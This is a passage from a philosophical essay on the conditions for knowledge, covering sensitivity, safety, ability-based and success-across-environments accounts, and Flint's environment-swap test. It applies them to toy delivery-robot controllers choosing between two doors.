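In Ernest Sosa's best-known objection, a woman drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building and infers a moment later that it is in the basement. Most people would say that she knows this. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, she would still have believed that it was in the basement, so her belief is not sensitive.

Many actions would be the same even if the relevant fact were different. If she asks the porter to collect the bag from the basement, she would have asked even if it had snagged. A digger wasp that feeds her young from memory would presumably bring a caterpillar even if the offspring had died since her last visit. A condition that denies knowledge in all such cases rules out much of what people and animals seem to know about things they are not currently observing. The fourth condition cannot restore this knowledge, because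 it only adds another requirement.

One reply depends on how the condition refers to the method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version requires that, if the bag were not in the basement, the woman would not believe via method M that it was. Perhaps the most likely reason for the bag not to be there is that she never dropped it. She would then not have formed the belief in this way, so she meets the condition. Baumann's formulation requires her to use the same method in the world where the bag is not in the basement, so we must imagine that she drops the bag and it fails to arrive. She would then believe that it had arrived, so she fails the condition.

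The more lenient version admits too much. Silvia is the spy who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Suppose that at any time other than 4 p.m., a colleague would have told her the time and she would not have looked at the clock. Then if it had not been 4 p.m., the clock would not have led her to believe that it was. She therefore passes the lenient version, though she is as lucky as before. The stricter version excludes her, but it also excludes the woman with the rubbish.

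Roush's probabilities depend on a similar choice. The woman scores well if we count all the times when the bag is not in the basement, because she usually has it in her kitchen and knows that it is there. She scores zero if we count only those when she has dropped it. She also cannot use Roush's rule for inference, because dropping a bag does not logically imply that it arrives. It is natural to credit her with knowledge because bags hardly ever snag in that chute, but her sensitivity would be the same however often they snagged.

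## Safety and the risk of easy error

People say the woman knew that the bag of rubbish had reached the basement, seemingly because it could not easily have snagged in the chute. Under the safety condition, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it using the same method. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, points out that if the bag only just missed a snag on the way down, the woman's belief is unsafe, but then we are also not tempted to say that she knew where the bag was.

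### Three versions of the condition

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard each state the safety condition differently. Sosa's 1999 version is the conditional B(p) □→ p, which means that if a person were to believe p, p would be true. *Beware of Safety* explains why checking only the nearest world where she believes p isn't enough. If her belief is true, that world is the actual one, so every true belief would count as safe, however lucky. Sosa's conditional therefore has to require that p be true in all nearby worlds where she believes p by the same method.

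Williamson wrote in 2000 that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". In a longer version, which Zhao quotes in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, he adds that if someone knows a proposition, their beliefs in similar propositions, formed at about the same time and on a similar basis, must also be true. Suppose a man looks at a tree and correctly judges that it is 600 inches tall. He does not know this, because he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree 601 inches tall.

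In Pritchard's original version, a belief is safe if it is true in most nearby worlds where the person forms it the same way, and in all the very close ones. The table shows which false beliefs each version allows.

| Version | Same belief, very close world | Same belief, less close world | Different belief, same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa | not allowed | not allowed | allowed |
| Williamson | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed if similar enough |
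| Pritchard's original | not allowed | allowed in a few worlds | allowed |

Williamson tolerates no easy error, and he defends this by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "safe". If none of a man's enemies could easily have shot him, and nobody else could either, then he was safe from being shot. That reasoning would fail if "safe" meant only that a risk was small, because several small risks can add up to a large one. Pritchard allows some error because luck comes in degrees. A man is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses him by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, because the possible world in which it kills him is closer to the actual one.

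On all three versions, an unlikely error may still be an easy one. In one of Pritchard's examples, Lottie concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost before hearing the lottery result. She is right, but he denies that she knows it, because very little would have to change for her ticket to win. She could come to know this from a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. The lottery story in the experiment by Pavese and colleagues showed that not everyone shares his verdict.

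### Why safety is not sensitivity reversed

Sensitivity, ¬p □→ ¬B(p), is the contrapositive of Sosa's conditional, but the two are not equivalent, because they are counterfactuals. With an ordinary "if", they would be, just as "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" is equivalent to "if it is not a mammal, it is not a dog". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterfactual example from David Lewis. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away, since he may have stayed away only to avoid her.

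Sensitivity depends on the nearest world where the fact is different, even if that world is distant, whereas safety depends only on errors in nearby worlds. In the building where a caretaker has bolted the right door shut, the always-left controller's drive to the left door is not sensitive, but it is safe as long as no world with an open right door is nearby.

An action or belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In one of Alvin Goldman's cases, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct 38°C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would not have formed any belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it is unsafe because in another nearby world she reads the thermometer without interruption and forms a false belief.

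Safety also avoids some of the problems sensitivity has with closure. The planning controller's action was not sensitive to the absence of a hidden loudspeaker, but if nobody could easily have installed one, the robot is safe in acting as though there were none.

In Kripke's red barn case, all the fake barns are green, so Henry could not easily have been wrong that there was a red barn in front of him. But if he believes there is a barn just because he sees something barn-shaped, he could easily have been looking at a green fake. Henry then meets Sosa's condition for the first belief but not the second, the same odd result that Nozick's condition gives. Williamson answers that a conclusion is safe when its basis includes the basis for the premises. If Henry infers that there is a barn from seeing that there is a red one, his conclusion is safe too, because no fake could have led him to it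 that way.

### Safe actions in World 1

We can apply safety to a machine by evaluating its actions instead of its beliefs. Suppose a machine does *a* by method M and reaches its goal. Its action is safe if *a* would have reached the goal in every nearby world where the machine does *a* by M.

If a robot drives left in World 1, we need to check only the nearby worlds where it also drives left. We assume the doors could easily have opened the other way, with the lamp and the sound changing to match, so World 2 is nearby.

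| Controller | Drives left in | Fails there in | Safe in World 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 | no |
| Lamp-follower | 1, 4 | 4 | only if World 4 is not nearby |
| Partial table, whole table as method | 1, 3, 4 | 4 | only if World 4 is not nearby |
| Partial table, single row as method | 1 | none | yes |
| Sound-follower | 1, 3 | none | yes |
| Complete table | 1, 3 | none | yes |
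| Inference and planning | 1, 3 | none | yes |

World 2 is enough to make always-left unsafe, but not the lamp-follower, which drives right in that world. The lamp-follower's safety depends on whether World 4 is nearby at all, whereas its sensitivity depended on which of the two worlds was nearer. If a single mechanism with a worn cable turns the lamp and opens the door, World 2 may be nearer than World 4 while both are nearby. The lamp-follower's action is then sensitive but unsafe.

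World 4 makes up 5% of deliveries, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it is nearby. If every event with some chance of happening were nearby, hardly any belief about the future would be safe. Pritchard's original condition allows some error in nearby worlds. The lamp-follower reaches the open door nine times out of ten when it drives left, so it passes that condition if World 4 is nearby but not very close. Always-left reaches the open door only half the time, which falls short of the "most" that the condition requires.

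### One row or the whole table

Whether the partial table is safe depends on what we count as the robot's method. If the method is using the whole table, the robot also drives left by that method in World 4, where the fallback takes it to a closed door. If the method is using the single row for "lamp left, sound left", the robot uses it only in World 1, where it can't go wrong.

In any lookup table, a row is relevant only in worlds where the robot receives that row's observation. If each row is a separate method, then every row that is correct in all nearby worlds is safe, however many other rows are wrong. Suppose somebody makes a table for 20 yes-or-no cues by tossing a coin for each of its 1,048,576 rows. If the cues determine which door is open, about half the rows will be correct, and all of those will be safe when each row counts as a separate method.

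The generality problem is the difficulty of saying how broadly to describe a method. A description can be too broad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person sees a pencil on a desk and backs away until it is a blur. If looking from nearby and looking from far away count as the same method, her mistakes at a distance would mean she didn't know there was a pencil even when she stood beside the desk.

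*Global Safety* (Hirvelä 2019) adapts another thermometer case from Goldman to show that a method can be described too narrowly. Tom has a box of thermometers, only one of which works. He picks that one at random and learns that his temperature is 38.2°C. If his method is using that particular thermometer, his belief is safe, even though he could easily have picked a faulty one and been wrong. A more accurate description of his method is taking a thermometer from the box.

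A row of the lookup table is partly like Tom's thermometer. Tom could have picked a different thermometer even if the temperature had been the same, whereas the robot uses a different row only if its observation is different. Using a correct row is therefore less lucky than Tom's pick. But if the lamp could easily have pointed the other way, the robot could easily have used another row, and it seems wrong to ignore what would have happened then.

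Hirvelä proposes counting every answer the person could easily have reached by the same method in the same inquiry. A child who knows that seven eights are fifty-six may wrongly remember six nines as fifty-six too. Her mistake does not make her answer to seven eights unsafe, because the two are different questions. But all the rows of the robot's table answer the same question, which door is open, so an error in any row the robot could easily have used makes its correct rows unsafe. This gives a reason, other than convenience, to treat the whole table as the method.

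The complete table and the planning controller both still count as safe. One could also divide the planner's method into four, one for each combination of signals, so the choice of method doesn't distinguish the planner from the table.

### The broken calculator

Sosa's version has trouble with truths that could not have been false. Pritchard imagines Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator and correctly believes the answer is 156. The calculator is broken and generates answers at random. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, Mathema's belief is not false in any of them, so it is safe by Sosa's condition.

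Pritchard's solution is to count a belief as safe only if the same method could not easily have led to a false belief, even one in a different proposition. The calculator could just as well have shown 157, and Mathema would have believed that instead, so the belief that the answer is 156 is unsafe.

*Modal Security* (2020) proposes a smaller extension, on which a belief that p is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief about whether p. On this version, someone who accepts a theorem because of a coin toss has an unsafe belief, since she could easily have rejected the theorem. But suppose she uses the coin to choose whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714, which is true, or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, which is false, and it picks the true one. If the coin had landed the other way, her false belief would have been about a different calculation, so only Pritchard's wider version counts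 her actual belief as unsafe.

The extension also deals with the chess program that prints "White wins" for every position, which passed Nozick's conditions whenever White had a forced win. Under Pritchard's condition, the program is unsafe if someone could easily have entered another position, because it would have printed "White wins" even if White was losing. The tablebase would have given the correct result for that position too.

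Some ordinary facts create the same difficulty because they hold in every nearby world. John Greco's example is Fred, who is colour-blind and believes that a frog is green. All the frogs in the area are green and could not easily have been another colour, so his belief could not easily have been false. But he could easily have looked at something red and thought it was green, so his belief is unsafe under Pritchard's extended condition.

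The extension doesn't exclude always-left in the building with the bolted door, although the case resembles Fred's. Fred's method produces beliefs about many objects, and some of those beliefs are false. The controller's method only ever produces one result, driving left, which is correct in every nearby world. Always-left is therefore safe on each version of the condition.

### The hidden helper

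Pritchard once defended a theory of knowledge based on safety alone, but he came to think that a belief can be safe without being knowledge. His main example is Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading fluctuates at random. Whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp is always right and could not easily have been wrong, but he doesn't know the temperature.

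Pritchard says that Temp's beliefs have the wrong direction of fit with the facts, because the temperature follows the beliefs when the beliefs should follow the temperature. He concludes that no modal condition of this kind can determine which follows the other, since such conditions only require beliefs and facts to match across a range of worlds.

The delivery robot could also have a helper, a porter who likes the always-left controller and opens the left door whenever the robot arrives. Every delivery succeeds, and none could easily have failed as long as the porter is dependable. But the left door is open because the robot is coming to it, so these successes don't show that the robot knew which door was open.

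Pritchard's other case is Alvin, who has a brain lesion. The lesion's only unusual effect is to make anyone who has it believe they have a brain lesion. A belief formed this way can't be false, but Alvin has no more insight into his condition than someone with a different delusion.

Zhao argues that safety doesn't even exclude every kind of luck. In a case from José Zalabardo, Roger asks his friend Novak whether the British intelligence service MI6 keeps human brains in vats and feeds them ordinary experiences. Novak wrongly believes that it does and lies to protect the secret, so he tells Roger the truth by mistake. The lie is true by luck, as it was when a deceitful but mistaken informant gave the right directions to Larissa. Yet no such vats exist in any nearby world, and Novak is reliable on every other subject, so Roger's belief seems safe even by Pritchard's wider standard.

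A defender could reply that Roger might easily have formed a false belief about what Novak thinks, and that this error should count too. Zhao answers that counting such errors would give the wrong result for pupils who learn about evolution from a creationist teacher. They can know what she taught them even though they could easily be wrong about what she believes.

### Success through ability

The usual response to Temp and Alvin is to require that the success come from the person's own ability. Sosa illustrates this with an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. If a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa treats knowledge as a performance of this kind, and Carter, in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, describes an apt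 belief as one that succeeds because of ability.

On Pritchard's later view, a person knows p if and only if her true belief is safe and is the product of her relevant cognitive abilities, so that her success is creditable to her to a significant degree. He doesn't think ability is enough by itself. In the version of the fake-barn case he uses, Barney looks at one of the few real barns in an area full of façades. His eyesight leads him to the truth in the normal way, but Pritchard denies that Barney knows he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

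Pritchard requires credit only "to a significant degree" because of the case of Jenny, a traveller who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The directions are correct, and most philosophers would say she now knows the way. But her informant deserves most of the credit, since Jenny did little beyond choosing someone who did not look mad or lost. Under a stricter requirement, almost no one could gain knowledge by asking.

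The ability requirement excludes the always-left controller even when its success is safe. Nothing about the controller explains why the left door is open, whether the caretaker bolted the other door or the porter helped. The sound-follower passes this part of the requirement because it reaches the open door by using its microphone to control its wheels. The complete table also passes, because its rows make the robot follow the signals.

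For Pritchard, however, an ability has to be both reliable and suitably integrated with the person's other dispositions for forming beliefs. The integration requirement excludes Alvin's lesion, which is perfectly reliable about the one belief it produces. Pritchard illustrates integration with the chicken-sexer, a stock character in philosophy who can tell the sex of chicks without knowing how she does it. Her ability works together with her other ways of forming beliefs. If she used it to judge that two chicks differed in sex, but they looked exactly alike to her, we would be less willing to say that she knew.

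It isn't clear how to apply this to a reflex. If integration only means a lack of conflict, the sound-follower passes, because it has no other disposition for its response to conflict with. If integration means that other information can affect the response, the sound-follower fails. So does a blink, since a woman may blink at a ball even when she knows there is thick glass in front of her. The second reading fits the usual judgement that reflexes are not knowledge better, but Pritchard's argument doesn't require it.

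A lookup table has the same difficulty with integration, and another with credit. Its builders chose the rows, so the credit for the robot's success might belong to them, as the credit for Jenny's belonged mostly to her informant. But the robot uses its own sensors on each delivery, so Pritchard's weaker requirement leaves room to give it significant credit. If somebody filled in the table by tossing coins and every row happened to be right, it would be more like Alvin's lesion, because it would be reliable but nobody's skill would explain why.

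Some critics think the added requirement fails even in the cases that prompted it. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that it doesn't guarantee the right direction of fit. Temp, for example, has good eyesight and knows how to read a thermometer. Either his use of those abilities earns him enough credit to meet the requirement, or we need to know why Jenny's modest contribution is enough for her. Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, argue that cases like Temp's also defeat Pritchard's treatment of necessary truths, and that restating safety in terms of risk instead of luck does not help.

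### Knowing after a narrow escape

Other critics deny that knowledge needs to be safe at all. In a case Juan Comesaña published in 2005, Andy is giving a Halloween party at a hard-to-find house. He hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests that the party is down the left road. Andy wants to keep Michael away, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers coming disguised as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy sends this guest down the left road, and the party is there.

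Comesaña says that the guest knows where the party is. But the guest could easily have worn the disguise, and he would then have heard the same words from Judy and formed the same belief, which would have been false. If Comesaña is right about both points, the guest's belief is knowledge even though it is not safe.

Sosa (2005) distinguishes beliefs that are safe outright from beliefs whose safety depends on some further fact. The guest's belief is safe given that he does not look like Michael. But according to *Safety*, a chapter that defends the safety requirement, Sosa's 2002 condition also requires the guest to rely on that fact when he accepts Judy's directions. He doesn't, because he has no idea that it matters. The chapter therefore proposes a weaker condition, on which it is enough that the further fact could not easily have been otherwise.

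By the time the guest reaches the crossroads, he has decided not to wear the disguise. According to the chapter, he has made the same decision in all nearby worlds, so his belief is safe after all. If he had tossed a coin to decide, he could easily have worn the disguise, but people would also be less inclined to say that he knew.

This reply depends on counting only the worlds that branch off after the decision. Other cases seem to need worlds that branch off earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sally, who sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. She doesn't know that they are red if the owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked the same. The owner arranged the shelves before she arrived, so the world in which she is mistaken has a different past. If we count worlds that branch off before the shoes were put out, a defender of the reply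 has to explain why we shouldn't count worlds that branch off just before the guest made up his mind.

The delivery robot raises the same question of timing. Suppose the caretaker opens the left door for robots without a red flag. For a robot with one, he opens the right door but leaves the lamp pointing left. The owner of the lamp-follower considers fitting a flag but decides not to. World 4 was close while the owner was deciding, but perhaps not when the robot set off.

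The choice of method matters more in Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh's cases. In one, a person drinks a glass of pure water and believes it is pure. Someone nearby could easily have added a toxin with no taste, smell or colour, but did not. In the other, a volunteer in a memory experiment drinks ordinary orange juice and correctly remembers how many flashes she has seen. The experimenters could easily have given her juice containing a drug that distorts memory. Both people seem to know, although they could easily have been wrong.

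Williamson replies that they would have used different methods in those other worlds. For him, drinking pure water and drinking poisoned water are different bases for a belief, even if the drinker can't tell them apart. Pritchard makes a similar point about a very reliable clock that could easily have malfunctioned but didn't. The person's basis is reading a working clock, so worlds where the clock is faulty don't count.

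Including parts of the world in a person's method protects safety, but it has a serious drawback. If Tom's method is reading a thermometer that works, he knows his temperature despite the box of faulty ones. Hirvelä rejects Pritchard's reply for this reason. The always-left controller could also count as safe, since if "driving left while the left door is open" is a method, it never fails. Anyone who defends safety this way needs a reason to include a working clock but not an open door. One possible reason is that the person uses the clock to find out the time, whereas the controller doesn't find out anything.

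Defenders can also answer a proposed counterexample with a dilemma. Thomas Grundmann, whom Zhao lists among the supporters of a wide safety condition, does this for a barn case in which the belief is supposed to be safe but lucky. If the driver could easily have looked at a fake barn, her belief is not safe. If she could not, it is less clear that she lacks knowledge. He thinks the condition survives every counterexample if it covers all the beliefs a method would produce in nearby worlds. One can use the same dilemma against supposed cases of unsafe knowledge, as *Safety* does with the Halloween party.

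The dilemma works because people's judgements about what could easily have happened tend to change with their judgements about knowledge. Williamson accepts this connection, and says that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. He offers safety as a way to understand knowledge, not as a method for detecting it. That is reasonable for Barney and the party guest, because people already have opinions about whether they know. It is less helpful for a robot or a lookup table, because whether the system knows is what is in dispute.

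### Credit for successes that nearly failed

In *Luck and normative achievements*, Guindon (2025) tries to avoid relying only on intuitions about knowledge. He argues that the case for safety is partly circular, because philosophers support the condition by saying that it explains why people in fake-barn country don't know, and support that judgement by saying that these people's beliefs could easily have been false. He also reports an experiment by Colaço and colleagues in which older participants were less likely than younger ones to say that such people know, so the judgement is not universal.

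Guindon's own argument compares knowledge with other achievements that exclude luck, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons. In his example, Danny rushes into a smoke-filled building, at some risk to herself, to rescue the dog she is fostering. The couple next door are usually at home but happen to be out. Danny loves dogs so much that she would have saved the dog even if the couple had been inside, which would have been wrong. Guindon thinks she still deserves credit, although she could easily have done the wrong thing.

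Guindon makes a similar argument about well-founded belief and then turns to knowledge. Efe plans to paint the red walls of her gallery white and light them with red lamps for Fahim's birthday. The shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls red and does not use the lamps. Fahim arrives, sees the red walls in ordinary light and believes that they are red. Guindon says that Fahim obviously knows this. But if the shop had sold Efe the right paint, Fahim would have seen white walls under red light and wrongly believed that they were red.

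Guindon admits that the comparison doesn't prove his conclusion, because knowledge might differ from the other achievements. There is reason to think it does. We can praise Danny for what she did with the situation she faced, whereas knowledge also helps us decide whom to rely on, and someone who could easily have been wrong is a poor choice. His gallery case is more persuasive than the comparison, since nothing was wrong with the light, the walls or Fahim's eyes.

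Guindon suggests this might distinguish Fahim from the driver among fake barns. The fakes are really there, while the misleading lamps are on only in another world. If that difference matters, the lamp-follower in World 1 could know which door is open even though somebody nearly disconnected the lamp that morning, as long as the lamp was working when the robot used it. Guindon leaves open whether it does matter. If it doesn't, he is willing to say that the driver looking at the one real barn knows it is a barn.

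## Success across different environments

The lamp-follower's action in World 1 was safe only if World 4 was not nearby. A different repair lists the relevant situations instead of measuring their distance from the actual one. It requires success across environments, so the system must reach its goal in a stated range of environments. A tester can then put a robot in each environment and count its deliveries.

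### Hawley's thesis about normal conditions

Katherine Hawley proposed a version of this for know-how in 2003. Her counterfactual success thesis, as Ludușan sets it out, is that a person knows how to do something only if she would succeed if she tried under normal conditions. Paul Snowdon's example shows why the conditions matter. If an explosion destroyed the world's sugar, a cook could no longer make Christmas pudding, but she would still know how, because she would succeed if there were sugar.

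Hawley does not think such success is sufficient for know-how. She adds a warrant condition, which is meant to play the role that justification plays in the traditional analysis of factual knowledge. In one of her cases, Susie believes that her smoking annoys Joe, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps her cigarette box whenever she smokes. Susie would annoy Joe every time she tried, so we could not tell from her record of success that she is wrong about how she does it.

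Some people also seem to know how to do things that they can't do. Bengson and Moffett describe Pat, who has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years. He has never been able to do them himself, but some of his students have won medals in international competitions. As Ludușan explains it, Hawley answers such cases by saying that we judge ability in worlds very close to the actual one but consider more distant worlds when we judge know-how. Pat's snow and skis are already normal, so the worlds in which he succeeds must be ones in which he himself is different, perhaps stronger or more agile.

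If the range of environments can include changes to the system, someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. Replacing the delivery robot's broken wheel seems fair, since the wheel has nothing to do with finding the open door. Correcting the rows of its table doesn't seem fair, because any controller would succeed if an engineer had given it the right policy.

Bengson and Moffett's second case is about Louis, a mathematician who knows a method for finding any digit of π. He could never find the 10^46th digit, because no human could do that much calculation. They conclude that the thesis is false, because Louis knows how to find that digit but would fail under any conditions remotely like normal ones.

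Ludușan replies that Louis has the general ability to find digits of π, but only at positions within human reach. Similarly, we say that Louis can multiply even though he couldn't multiply two numbers with 10^46 digits each. Ludușan therefore restricts the thesis to tasks that a person could achieve in at least one accessible nearby world.

The reply is convincing about Louis, but "within human reach" gives no standard for a machine. A more useful question is what would happen if the system had more resources. Louis could find the digit using the method he already has if he had enough extra time and paper, but extra memory would only give the robot's complete table room for more rows, with no way to fill them.

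### Success, control and knowledge

Joshua Shepherd explains control in terms of success in similar circumstances. Roughly, an agent exercises control when her behaviour matches her plan closely enough and follows a causal route that would reliably lead to success across a well-selected set of circumstances. Repeated success across such a set would therefore show control in a way that one lucky shot would not.

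If control required knowledge, repeated success might be a good sign of knowledge. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese hold that a person controls what she is doing if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it. Carter and Shepherd (2023) argue in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* that this theory is too demanding.

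One of their examples is the golfer Justin Rose, who was leading the professional tour in putts of 10 to 15 feet when they wrote, holing 43% of them. He clearly has a good deal of control over such putts, but he misses more often than not, so he doesn't know that the ball is going in even when it is. In the earlier *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (2022), Shepherd and Carter make the same point about the baseball player Albert Pujols, who got a hit in 35.9% of his official at-bats in 2003, when the league average was 26.3%. They conclude that intentional action tolerates more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge does.

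Carter and Shepherd also give a case without a low success rate. Artemis, the goddess of the hunt, skilfully shoots one of ten deer in a field. Invisible force fields protect the other nine, and she could easily have aimed at one of those. They say she controls her shot but doesn't know that she is shooting a deer, for the same reason that Barney doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Anyone who thinks Barney does know will reject this case, but that doesn't affect the argument from Rose and Pujols.

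Their argument is weaker when applied to knowing how. They accept that if knowing how to do something is just a practical ability for particular circumstances, it is most plausibly the same as control. They object to theories on which knowing how consists in knowing a fact about how to do the thing. They imagine a skilled hitter, Ichiro, facing a softball pitcher whose delivery he has never seen. He has no idea whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and hits the ball. He had control without knowing in advance that his method was a way to hit this pitch.

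The always-left controller succeeds in 50% of deliveries, which is a better rate than Rose's or Pujols's, so control must depend on how much a system improves on chance, not on the success rate alone. Ludușan's statistical version of Hawley's thesis includes a comparison with chance. He uses Ronald Fisher's experiment with a colleague, Muriel Bristol, who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She had to pick out the four cups, from a set of eight, that had the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so she had a 1.4% chance of getting them all right by guessing. Always-left does no better than a guess between the two doors, whereas the lamp-follower does much better.

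But a low success rate need not count against every kind of knowledge. Rose knows where the hole is even when he misses, just as the planning controller knew which door was open even when it lost a wheel.

### Which environments count, and how much

Success across environments is a weighted average. Suppose that E is the set of environments, w(e) is the weight of environment e, with all the weights adding up to 1, and S(π, e) is the probability that policy π reaches the goal in e. The score is

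Σ w(e) · S(π, e),

where the sum runs over E. A system passes if its score is at least some threshold. The robot's original success rate was a score of this kind, with four worlds as the environments and their shares of deliveries as the weights. Ludușan similarly treats the possible outcomes of Fisher's experiment as possible worlds, and their probabilities as weights.

Another building has a third door in the middle. In 10% of deliveries, the middle door is open, the lamp points to it, and the sound comes from it. The other 90% are as before. We assume that the sensors can register the middle direction and that every controller except the tables and always-left can steer towards it. The complete table has no row for the middle-door signals, so it does nothing.

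We could also keep the two doors but change how the signals relate to them. Suppose the lamp is always right, but in 10% of deliveries an echo makes the sound come from the closed door. Suppose also that the planner has no information about the echo and relies on the sound as before.

| Controller | Original four worlds | With a third door | With an echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | 50% | 45% | 50% |
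| Lamp-follower | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Partial table | 95% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Sound-follower | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Complete table | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Inference and planning | 100% | 100% | 90% |

With the third door, the complete table no longer does as well as the planner. The sound-follower still does, because driving towards a sound works for any number of doors. If the table's result shows that it lacked knowledge, the third door gives no similar reason to deny that the sound-follower has knowledge. With the echo, the lamp-follower scores best, although the robot is unchanged.

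The tester has to choose which regularities to assume before measuring anything, because including every possible environment with equal weight gives every controller the same score. Two doors, two lamp positions and two directions for the sound make eight combinations. Each pair of signals occurs equally often with the left door open and with the right, so every controller scores exactly 50%. A controller can do better than chance only if the weights favour environments in which the signals help predict which door is open.

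The right set of environments depends partly on what we are asking. A woman can know the way home without being able to find her way around another city. Similarly, the table's failure at a third door shows that it lacks a more general competence with doors, but it may still have registered which of two doors was open in World 1. If the question concerns only that fact, a defender of the table can reasonably insist on the narrower set.

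An average can also hide a complete failure in a rare environment. The table scores 90% with a third door, even though it never delivers there. The alternative is to require a minimum score in every environment. This stricter standard needs no weights, but the choice of environments matters even more, because adding one can turn a pass into a failure.

### Flint's environment-swap test

Alex Flint noticed that a system often becomes less flexible as it learns, whereas the last four repairs to the definition all treat broader success as a good sign. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer that has only enough power to send one message to a satellite. It combines noisy radio observations into an estimate of the satellite's position. Suppose there are ten possible positions. Wherever the satellite is when the computer starts scanning, the computer will eventually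 find it. Just before the computer transmits, however, it will succeed only if the satellite is at the estimated position. If we moved the satellite at random at that moment, the computer's chance of success would fall to 10%.

Flint proposes putting a system in one environment, moving it to another partway through, and comparing it with a system that was in the second environment from the start. The tester repeats this for many environments similar to the original. The system has accumulated knowledge of its first environment to the extent that the move makes it perform systematically worse.

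His main example compares two go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans accordingly. If somebody replaces a right turn with a left one just as this kart enters it, the kart will have partly committed to turning right by the time it has made the few observations it needs to detect the change. It will do worse than if it had approached a left turn normally. The other, simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects itself a little and carries on. The swap doesn't affect this kart, because it would have bumped its way round the left turn anyway.

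A third kart drives like the second but also records everything its sensors detect. It contains more information about the course than the planning kart does, but the swap doesn't make it perform any worse. The test therefore separates information that guides action from information that is only stored. One commenter objected that Flint's reason for crediting the sunken ship with knowledge applies here too. If an accurate map counts as knowledge even when nobody steers by it, then seemingly so does an accurate recording.

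Flint's test looks for lost robustness and Hawley's thesis concerns success in many circumstances, but the two are compatible because they apply at different stages. Hawley considers what would happen if someone tried from the beginning, when the planning kart can handle both left and right turns. Flint moves the kart later, after it has used this general ability to learn about a particular turn. A system that can learn about many environments could therefore do well by Hawley's standard and still do badly after Flint's swap, because it has learned about only one of them.

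### Trying the swap on the delivery robot

Suppose each robot starts in World 1, where the left door is open, and a tester moves it to World 2, where the right door is open. Every controller chooses a door once and doesn't check the signals again, except the sound-follower, which keeps steering towards the sound as it drives. The table also includes a new robot that tosses a coin to choose its door.

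| Controller | Success if it started in World 2 | Success after the move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-left | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Lamp-follower | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Partial table | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Complete table | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Inference and planning | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Sound-follower | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Coin-tosser, when the coin chose left | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Coin-tosser, averaged over the toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

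The test gives the right result for always-left but seems to fail for the coin-tosser, which chose left by luck. After the move, this robot never delivers, whereas a coin-tosser that started in World 2 would have had an even chance of delivering. This difference of 50 percentage points suggests that the first robot knew something.

Averaging over the coin removes the problem. Among many coin-tossers moved from World 1, half have already made the choice that succeeds in World 2, so on average they do as well as those that started there. Flint asks whether performance is systematically worse, which can reasonably be read as including this averaging. On that reading, the tester must run the robot many times and let its random choices vary between runs, because one robot tested after a single toss doesn't provide enough evidence.

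The test does not distinguish the complete table from the planner, because both commit to a door after one look. Either would lose nothing if it could check the signals again after the move. The sound-follower survives the swap only because it checks continuously, so a very attentive planner would get the same result as a reflex. Flint accepts that a sophisticated enough kart could cope with turns that change shape, but replies that the tester can still catch it out if its model of the course takes time to build. But the size of the loss then depends on how slowly the system updates, which is different from how much it knows.

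A mistaken commitment also produces a loss. In World 4 the lamp sends the lamp-follower left, although the right door is open. If the tester moves the lamp-follower to World 2 after it has chosen, it will fail there, though it would have succeeded had it started there. To count only true information, the test must therefore also check that the state suits the original environment. Even this isn't enough, because ordinary physical changes can produce the same loss. A wall-bumping kart that picks up speed on a long straight hasn't gained knowledge, but it may then crash in a sharp corner that it would have taken safely from a slow start.

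Some knowledge helps a system perform better when it is moved to a new environment. Flint imagines someone who grew up without technology and then learns to use a search engine, which helps her find food, housing and health care. She now does better in most places that have working search engines. But Flint points out that she also depends more on search engines being accurate, and that there are far more physically possible ways for them to be wrong than right. The result can therefore depend on which environments the tester counts. Her new skill appears as a loss if the tester counts every such configuration, but as a gain if the tester counts only ordinary cities.

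### Moving something in a closed system

The swap test may not work in the closed physical system that Flint started from. Such a system has one history, and nobody outside it can move the kart. The history therefore doesn't directly show what the kart would have done on another turn.

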